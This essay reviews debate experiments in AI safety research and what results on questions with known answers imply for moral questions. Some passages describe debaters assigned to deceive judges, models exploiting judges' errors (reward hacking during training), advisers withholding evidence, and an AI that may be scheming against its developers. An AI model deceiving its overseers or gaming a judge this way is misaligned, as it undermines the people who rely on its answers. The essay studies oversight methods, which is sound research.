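# What debate experiments on questions with known answers imply for moral questions

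## How debate is tested and what an answer key is used for

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who picks one. The judge is a person, or a language model standing in for a person, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. The aim is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. When they can't, the model learns to give answers that sound right, and a rater who sees only one fluent answer may not know where to look for the mistake. Debate gives a second system of equal ability an incentive to point it out.

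Most of what researchers know about how well debate works comes from questions whose answers they already knew. They have tested it on reading comprehension, physics puzzles, mathematics, code and contested factual claims, and counted how often the judge chose the correct answer. Nobody can do this for a question such as whether it is wrong to eat animals, because there is no agreed answer key. Experimenters used the answer key for more than scoring, and how much of their evidence is still informative without one depends on what they used it for.

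### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two agents are given a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The paper proposes the game as a way to train a system, which would debate copies of itself much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. Once the system debated well, a user could take its opening answer and skip the debate.

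The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees no way of changing the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters have followed only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments about where to go. The judge can still treat the result as evidence about the whole tree, because a strong debater who could have won by another path would have taken it.

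The mathematical case for this comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one agent gives it solutions to check, it can answer those in NP. If two agents take turns for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than P or NP.

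Counting primes shows how the trick works. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^n$. The judge can test one number for primality but can't go through all of them. So Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half he named, and after about $n$ rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply. This example was offered only as an analogy, since its judge never makes a mistake and its agents have unlimited computing power.

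With human judges, the proposal rests on the hypothesis that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this holds, the game's equilibrium (the point at which neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone) is for both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it fails, the same training produces systems that are good at misleading people. They said the hypothesis had to be tested empirically in each setting, and they were specifically worried about human judges because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They thought one could easily trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a picture and still doubt it on a complex moral question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later the same year, asked whether the hypothesis holds outside statements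 that are easy to fact-check.

### Why researchers start from answers they know

Debate is hard to test because it is intended for questions whose answers nobody can check. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that developers with another source of truth would train models on that and not need debate, while developers without one cannot tell whether a debate ended on the right answer. Their solution was to start in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. These questions can stand in for ones that nobody can check because the judge still has to choose between two better-informed advocates, but the experimenters can tell whether the judge chose correctly.

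To test debate, experimenters have to give the debaters an advantage over the judge in knowledge or ability. In the 2018 paper, the debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, against 59.4% when the pixels were random. Later experimenters hid a text from the judge, had experts debate before a layperson, or had a weaker language model judge stronger ones. These designs are all related to sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model to try to match the answers of experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the experts with the correct answers recorded in existing datasets.

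Only some questions with known answers are suitable for testing debate. Irving and Askell wanted the wrong answer to be plausible and the full proof of the right one to be too long to fit in the debate. They also wanted the judge to have something to check, since a debate can't settle the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw. They admitted that their requirements can conflict. Researchers testing whether ethical bias distorts a judge's verdicts will tend to pick subjects on which people disagree, where reliable answers are hardest to find.

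### One session, from question to score

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a version with people in all three roles, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each session begins with a reading comprehension question about a science fiction story and two possible answers. One is the answer the dataset marks as correct, and the other is the wrong answer its annotators found most tempting. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't. The judge starts by writing down a probability for each answer. This prior belief was nearly always close to 50/50 because the stories are fiction.

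The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlights real quotations, so the judge knows that those words come from the story. The judge then comments, asks questions and updates the two probabilities, and the debaters respond in turn. This repeats until the judge decides to stop. The judge's last probabilities are the verdict. Everyone then learns which answer was correct.

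The judge's score is

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42; at 80% on the wrong answer the score is about −2.42. Calling it 50/50 at the outset and going home scores −1. The logarithm is there to make honesty pay. A judge who is really 80% sure and reports 80% can expect about −0.72 before the length penalty, and one who is equally sure but reports 99% can expect about −1.34. The small charge for each extra round keeps judges from prolonging the debate until they have more or less read the story.

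The experimenters compute judge accuracy, the share of verdicts across many sessions that match the answer key. If judges also state their confidence, the experimenters can compute calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the judges are right.

Other groups vary the routine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds and 900 words. In their simplest format, a human or model judge only reads the finished transcript. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) focused more on the judge's initial belief. They chose scientific and technological topics on which laypeople often hold a false belief, asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100,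 showed them the debate, and asked again.

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge's accuracy when given the question and the two answers but no debaters. Carro and colleagues get this baseline from the answer each judge gives before the debate. If the judge normally can't see the text, experimenters may also test one who can, to find out how much accuracy could have improved.

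Michael and colleagues introduced the other usual comparison, consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser one of the two answers to argue for, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one. The adviser gets twice the space per turn, so the judge reads as much as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where one persuasive source may be wrong and there is no opponent to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, because a user typically reviews one model's answer.

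Consultancy is probably too easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because it assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Real models are not deliberately wrong that often. When the model they used as adviser could choose, it picked the correct answer on between 71% and 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Open consultancy therefore lets the adviser defend the answer it would have chosen anyway. What a debate result shows depends on which comparison was used. Beating consultancy shows that having an opponent is better than hearing an unopposed advocate who is often wrong. To show that the judge gained something by listening, debate has to beat the judge working alone, which is a harder test in any study where the judge can see all the evidence.

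### Four jobs for the answer key

Experimenters need the answer key before a debate begins if they are going to assign sides. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, both agents choose their answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But in their experiment they made one agent honest and the other a liar, and most later researchers have done something similar. Michael and colleagues assigned answers so that exactly one debater would defend the truth, which let them test whether judges could find it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives another reason to assign sides: a model made to argue for the right answer exactly half the time stands in for one that does not reliably act in its supervisor's interest. The key isn't needed at this stage if the debaters choose for themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward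 Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model propose a solution and a second model agree or disagree with it, and used the key only afterwards.

The most obvious use of an answer key is to score the judge. Accuracy, calibration and the logarithmic score all require one. The key records the answer that the question's writer marked as correct, which may not be the true one. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer that was, so a judge could do better by guessing what the writer had in mind or what mistakes the writer might have made. Their debaters, who had read the stories, thought that about one question in ten was a toss-up and that on a few the marked answer was wrong. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. They noted that a system answering real users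 has no question writer to defer to and has to interpret an ambiguous question in light of the user's situation, goals and values.

Judges can also learn from the answer key. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate and held sessions to review the debates that had gone wrong, so that judges could adjust. They wanted to get closer to how skilled players would behave, but acknowledged that a working debate system might not be able to give such feedback. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, told judges nothing about their results after the initial training. They cut the pool from 30 judges to 21 based on how much judges agreed with one another and how well they explained themselves, to avoid selecting on correct answers. Whether judges got feedback matters for moral questions, because nobody can help judges improve on those by showing them the answers.

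Finally, experimenters use the answer key to choose between protocols or decide how long to train. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019 about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates seemed unlikely to reach that target, partly because dishonest debaters kept dodging questions, so the team rewrote the rules to narrow the argument to one specific claim, and later added cross-examination. They also required questions with one clearly right answer, which were harder to find than expected. For several promising questions, they tried to construct the dishonest case and found it pretty reasonable.

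During training, the answer key reveals judge exploitation, in which a model wins verdicts through the judge's errors. The judge's approval alone can't reveal this, because the model has learned to obtain that approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) therefore uses mathematics, where final answers can be checked, to track real accuracy during training. A developer who can see that accuracy can stop training when it peaks. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles for a similar reason. They suggest testing before deployment whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does, which also requires a key.

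Some of these choices can be made without an answer key. Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters' prompts on win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. Measuring win rate doesn't require knowing which debater was right.

### What "correct" could mean for a moral question

A moral question asks what someone ought to do, or whether an act, a rule or an outcome is right, fair or good. People can agree on all the relevant facts and still answer it differently. Two doctors, for example, may accept the same survival odds for every patient but disagree about who should get the last ventilator. Most real cases also involve factual questions, since values are entangled with a great many facts, as Irving and Askell point out. A debate about the ventilator may spend most of its length on survival odds, and that part may well have an answer key. For the moral part, "correct"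 could mean any of three things.

A right answer to a moral question could mean one that is right whatever people think of it, so that everyone alive could be mistaken. Philosophers call this view moral realism. It implies that an answer key exists in principle, though nobody can show that they have it. In a footnote, Irving and Askell say it is debated whether any actions are good in an "objective and universal sense", and they set the idea aside because nobody can yet use it as a target for training.

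It could mean the reflective judgement of a person or a group, which is the sense Irving and Askell use. The correct answer is then the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, as long as they liked to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy. They expect some disagreements between individuals and between cultures to survive it, in which case there would be several answer keys. They are also unsure that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays only a part.

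Judge accuracy on the moral part of a question could also mean nothing at all. Some philosophers think that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe anything. Others think that they try to describe moral facts but that there aren't any. On either view, a judge's verdict could still rest on true or false beliefs about the ventilator and the patients, and it could still fit or clash with the same judge's other verdicts. But there would be no judge accuracy on the moral part of the question for researchers to measure.

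## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Some of the clearest gains from debate come from experiments in which the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. In these hidden-text debates, the judge sees only the arguments and whatever extracts the debaters choose to quote. Between 2022 and 2024, four studies took their questions from the same dataset, which makes them easier to compare than most work on debate. Two let judges look briefly at the story and found that debate didn't help, while the two that hid the story found that it did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared debate with different things.

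### Where the answer key comes from

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of up to about 6,000 words. They wanted questions that people could answer after reading the whole text but not after skimming it. Most of the texts are stories, largely science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

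They hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. For each text, a writer composed ten questions with four possible answers each. Five readers per question then had 40 seconds to search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five readers answered after reading the text with no time limit. These untimed readers also said whether the question had one best answer and which wrong option was the most tempting.

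Pang and colleagues set the answer key by majority vote among the untimed readers and the question's writer, whose vote could not break a tie. They kept a question only if one answer got more than half the votes and most readers found the question clear and answerable. About 88% of the questions met both conditions. The majority disagreed with the writer on about 4%. When three new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time. The figure was 89.1% on the harder half of the dataset, made up of questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

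The answer key records what careful readers agreed on, and a bonus for matching the majority gave them a reason to agree. This isn't much of a worry with a story, because the readers had all seen the same words and anyone who doubts the key can read the story and check. A key for moral questions made in the same way would record a majority opinion, with nothing comparable to check it against.

Later experimenters narrowed the questions further. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues also required that every untimed reader had called the question unambiguous and that the question's writer had agreed with the majority. These filters are sensible for getting a reliable answer key, but they remove the questions on which well-informed people disagree, as they do on all contested moral questions.

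### Two studies that found no gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested about the simplest possible version of debate. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read a story and argued either for the right answer to a question or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times larger if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

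The judges were 194 online workers. They had access to the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, which was too little time to read it. They alternated between three conditions. In one they got only the story, in another they also got both sides' extracts, and in the last they got the extracts and the arguments.

Judges were more accurate when they had the extracts, but adding the arguments didn't help further. Judges given only the story answered between 62.5% and 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Accuracy was between 67.7% and 71.7% when judges also had the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

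One possible reason was that the two sides had written independently, so neither had rebutted the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested this by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also selected the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and the extracts, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant.

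Judges in this study could also abstain. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the arguments made almost no difference to how often judges were wrong. Bad writing doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Team members reread a sample and rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals responded to the argument they were supposed to rebut.

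While rereading, Parrish and colleagues noticed that the wrong answer was often plainly false, so its defender had to lie or quote out of context. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and on these the two arguments were about equally convincing. Several of the raters thought such questions might be "truly debatable", and Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made the dataset especially hard to use for debate. This was an impression from four stories rather than a measured drop in judge accuracy. Still, interpretive questions are probably the closest thing in QuALITY to a moral disagreement, since two people can know the story equally well and give different answers.

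### Human debaters and a hidden story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran sessions in which the judge could not open the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them student debaters, completed 413 sessions between February and August. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the debaters or the adviser in some sessions, but the judge was always a person.

With human debaters, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancy sessions. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story. Only the human debates gave judges a better average score (−0.89) than the −1 for declaring 50/50 at the start, while human consultancy averaged −1.24.

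The ten-point gap is not overwhelming evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time if debate and consultancy were equally good. The researchers added consultancy only in June, so the two conditions involved slightly different groups of people. The gap was still statistically significant, though only barely, after they adjusted for who was judging.

Judges did about as well with GPT-4's debates (78% correct) as with its consultancies (80%). GPT-4 used the story poorly. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates it had already quoted. Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant defended it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did, which is less often than they rejected the right answer when GPT-4 defended it.

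GPT-4 consultancy looked good because GPT-4 either didn't try very hard to deceive or wasn't able to. Michael and colleagues took the overall pattern as a sign that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as debaters become more skilled. But they had only two skill levels to compare, and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either of the human ones.

### Model debaters selected for persuasiveness

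Khan and colleagues could test that idea better because they could vary how persuasive the debaters were. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In the main human test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after reading or taking part in a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When a language model judged, it was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between the unaided judge and the one that read the story.

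To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, up to 16 in the main experiments. A second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, estimated which version was most likely to persuade a judge, and only that version went into the transcript. In some runs, another model also criticised a draft and the debater revised it. None of this used the answer key. The researchers made 20 debaters by varying the model and the amount of selection, then played them against one another in a tournament and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

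Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. As a result, judges were more accurate when copies of a highly rated debater argued with each other than when copies of a weak one did. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped advisers with the wrong answer more than advisers with the right one, and judge accuracy fell.

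Khan and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because developers had already trained these models to be helpful and honest, which made them good at defending right answers and left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The same is presumably true in debate, but there an opponent who has read the story can answer a clever falsehood.

The consultancy result is more worrying for questions without an answer key. The same selection procedure won over judges more often in both formats, as it was designed to, so someone who could see only the win rates would have seen success both times. Only the answer key showed that judges were becoming more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

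The persuasion result has some limits. Picking the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a debater to persuade than training it to win, which other researchers have since done with the same dataset. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also less clear when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. The models are now several generations old, so current debaters and judges probably would not produce the same percentages.

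### Why the later studies found a gain

| Study | Debaters | What the judge could see of the story | Length | Judge accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | All of it for 90 seconds, plus extracts | One argument each | 68–72% | 72–74% with extracts but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | All of it for up to five minutes, plus extracts | Argument and rebuttal | 72% | 75% with extracts but no arguments |
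| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 3.8 rounds on average | 78% | 80% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | Three rounds | 88% | 78% in consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | Three rounds | 76% | 54% in consultancy, 48% unaided |

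Michael and colleagues offered several reasons why they found a gain when the 2022 studies had not. One was the length of the debates. A writer in 2022 knew in advance which argument would be the last, so a lie in it would go unanswered, while in the open-ended debates the opponent might always get another turn. This sounds right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues got their gain with a fixed limit of three rounds. When they varied the limit, their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges got worse as the debate went on.

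Another suggestion was that judges benefited from being able to ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges and found that accuracy was identical whether judges questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript. This surprised them, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Debater skill probably made some difference, since human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models. But it's hard to say whether the student debaters were better than the 2022 writers, who had also been through a selection process and whose arguments got good marks.

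The studies did measure different things, because their comparison groups got different evidence. In all four, the debaters could show the judge genuine extracts. But in 2022 the comparison group got the same extracts, which writers for both sides had picked, so Parrish and colleagues were testing whether arguments help a judge who already has the best evidence for each answer. In the later studies, the comparison group got evidence from one side only, or none. If the one-turn study had compared debate with the story alone, it would have shown a gain of between one and five points.

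Khan and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the 2022 one, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They let debaters use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. The judge was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, as it had in 2022, because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more material to use. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because debates with both are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

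The 2022 judges also needed the debaters less, because they could search the story themselves and were right about two-thirds of the time without any help. A judge who cannot open the story can learn about it only from the debaters. Carro and colleagues summarise the record similarly, writing that short debates failed on QuALITY, that debates over a text hidden from the judge beat consultancy, and that the advantage becomes unreliable once nothing is hidden. Hiding the text and changing the baseline seem to account for most of the difference, but this is a best guess, since no single experiment has varied all these features separately.

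### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every session with human debaters or consultants in which the judge picked the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong, often noting more than one cause. Each format had only about 25 such sessions, so the percentages are rough.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. Judges asked for evidence for the other answer, but the adviser could reply that the story contained none. An honest adviser might give the same reply, and the judge had no good way to tell the two apart. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 74% of their failed consultancies.

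An opponent largely solves this problem, because they have also read the story and want the missing evidence to come out. The remaining failures in the debates were mostly due to debaters or judges doing their jobs badly. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Khan and colleagues found much the same with model debaters. In 67% of their failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly.

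Michael and colleagues found this encouraging because better debaters should leave out less. But they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would also improve, and that their own debaters may not have found the most effective ways to deceive a judge.

Another common cause was a false hunch of the judge's, which the dishonest debater exploited in 29% of the failed debates. That is a fairly high figure for questions about obscure science fiction stories. Khan and colleagues found a much lower figure, 5%, so it may depend a lot on who is debating and who is judging.

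People's intuitions about moral questions are usually stronger than the hunches judges had in the QuALITY debates, and relying on them is much less clearly a mistake. Many philosophers treat the intuition that an act is wrong as some evidence that it is wrong. The QuALITY answer key showed which hunches were false. Moral questions have no such key, so a researcher reading the transcript of a moral debate could see that an intuition had decided the verdict but not whether it had misled the judge.

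Judges had some sense of when they might be wrong, and they were better calibrated in human debates than in consultancies. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts on finished transcripts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on those 94% of the time. But the judges in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident at the top of the scale. They were right 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% sure.

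### What the experimenters said about ethical questions

Michael and colleagues warned against assuming that their result would carry over to political, ethical or otherwise ideologically charged issues, where they wrote that debate "might have different properties". They also noted that their judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment could not show whether debate works on someone who already has a firm view or looks mainly for evidence that confirms it. They recommended testing judges on questions where they hold strong and mistaken beliefs.

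When a question was ambiguous, the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had to work out what the question writer had in mind, and there was a fact of the matter about that. In real use there is no such writer, and they worried that debaters might exploit the ambiguity. A debater could talk the judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer that goes against the judge's own interests or violates broader moral norms.

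In a moral debate, people often disagree mostly about how to frame the question. If two patients need the last ventilator, one debater may describe the decision as saving as many years of life as possible, while the other describes it as giving each patient an equal chance. A judge who accepts either description has nearly reached a verdict. In the QuALITY experiments, a judge who accepted a misleading description of the question would lose points, but in the ventilator case no one could say which description was misleading.

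### What a quotation gives the judge

Khan and colleagues checked quotations with simple software that searched the story for the debater's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. If it found them, it labelled the quotation as verified, and judges were instructed to trust only quotations with that label. The label doesn't establish that the words mean what the debater claims, or that the next sentence doesn't contradict them. The judge depends on the opponent to expose such problems, for example by quoting the next sentence.

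Of 16 human judges who answered a survey during the experiments, 13 said they mostly relied on these extracts when deciding. Judges can rely on them too much. In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, each additional extract made judges about three to four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it came with, even when that answer was wrong.

The comparison between quotations and arguments suggests that judges relied on more than the quality of the arguments, at least in debates that included verified quotations. A large part of what helped them was evidence, which two motivated people or models had searched for in a text the judge couldn't open. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which still uses the hidden-text design on QuALITY, nevertheless says the judge must decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". Khan and colleagues said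 their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't find out. They expected other subjects to have their own kinds of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

Some ethical disputes also involve evidence of this kind. In the ventilator case, a debater could quote the patients' medical records or the hospital's written policy on who gets priority. A judge who hadn't read either would be in much the same position as the judges in these experiments, and debate might well help.

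The debaters may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a younger patient should have priority over an older one. Neither then has a passage to reveal. They can propose a principle, describe a similar case or point out a consequence the judge overlooked, and any of these may change the judge's mind. But no software could label the principle as verified, and the opponent can't refute it by quoting more of the text.

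## Debates in which the judge sees all the evidence

When a judge already has all the evidence, debaters can help only by reasoning about it better than the judge would alone, for example by catching a calculation error or raising a case the judge had missed. Experimenters therefore usually choose a judge that is a weaker language model than the debaters. The results are less encouraging than in experiments that hide a text from the judge. In the broadest study, debate beat consultancy but barely improved on letting the judge answer alone. A later study found clear gains, but only with some pairs of models.

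### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 128 questions for each of nine tasks and reduced the choices for each question to one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that helped answer the question, as in the earlier QuALITY experiments. In five others, the judge and the debaters saw the same text. These covered school mathematics (where the two answers were short programs), logic puzzles, very hard science questions, exam questions from many subjects, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which everyone could see.

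They left one subject, business ethics, out of the exam questions. Khan and colleagues had also excluded it, because its questions lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They argued for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words a turn. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images. No people took part, so the study shows how weak models judge stronger ones, and people may or may not judge them similarly.

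### Little gain over the judge working alone

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Whether it also beat the judge working alone depended on the task and the judge.

| What the judge could see | Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question but not the article | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Question but not the article | Gemma 7B | No better |
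| Everything (text) | GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Everything (text) | Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Everything (text) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |
| Everything (text) | Gemma 7B | Lower |
| Everything (text and images) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The p-values give the chance of a gap at least that large if debate made no difference. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B was probably too weak a judge to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger debater to learn from. Debate gave the two judges in between a small benefit or none. Even on the tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with the article itself than with a debate about it.

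Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models were poor judges partly because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. A follow-up experiment, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, supports this. Without training as a judge, GPT-3.5 never did better with debaters than alone, whichever model was debating. Debate helped only after the experimenters fine-tuned it to judge. Supervised training of this kind needs examples of correct verdicts, so it also requires an answer key.

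Most changes to the debate itself had little effect on judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut the three rounds to one without changing accuracy significantly. Letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts helped the debaters win but didn't help the judge. When judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, their accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

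Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect, mostly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. When the judge could see everything, it mattered less who was debating. They suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. That seems right, and it means that the trend Khan and colleagues found, the most hopeful in the QuALITY experiments, may not carry over to questions on which everyone has the same facts.

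### When the adviser chooses its side

Debate's win over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because an adviser with an assigned side has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 84% of the closed questions (text questions with nothing hidden from the judge), so a judge could score 84% just by always agreeing with an adviser who defended that answer.

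Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to argue for, as a way of getting answers from an AI that may be scheming against its developers. The proposal requires the developers to train the AI to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested the idea without that training. They kept only the consultancy sessions in which the adviser argued for the answer the same model gave when asked directly. For the matching version of debate, they called the debater arguing for the model's own answer the protagonist and measured how often the judge sided with it.

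Debate lost its lead over consultancy when the adviser could choose which answer to defend. On tasks where judges could not see the article, they were more accurate with this open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. So a good part of debate's advantage in the original comparison came from forcing the adviser to defend wrong answers.

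Open consultancy did much worse when the adviser was mistaken. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate they were slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Overall accuracy on the closed questions combines the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.84\,a + 0.16\,r$$

where $a$ is the share of the model's right answers that the judge accepts and $r$ is the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. Because the model is usually right, a judge who accepts one percentage point fewer of its right answers must reject about five points more of its wrong ones to break even. This makes trusting the model look like a good policy. But if developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, a judge who accepts its mistakes will reward them, and Kenton and colleagues think debate is less likely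 to do this. For moral questions, nobody knows what numbers to put in place of 0.84 and 0.16, so nobody can say how much trust in the model would be too much.

### Five pairings on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main comparison from the start. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue their case over two rounds, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Neither method requires a model to argue against its own assessment of the solution.

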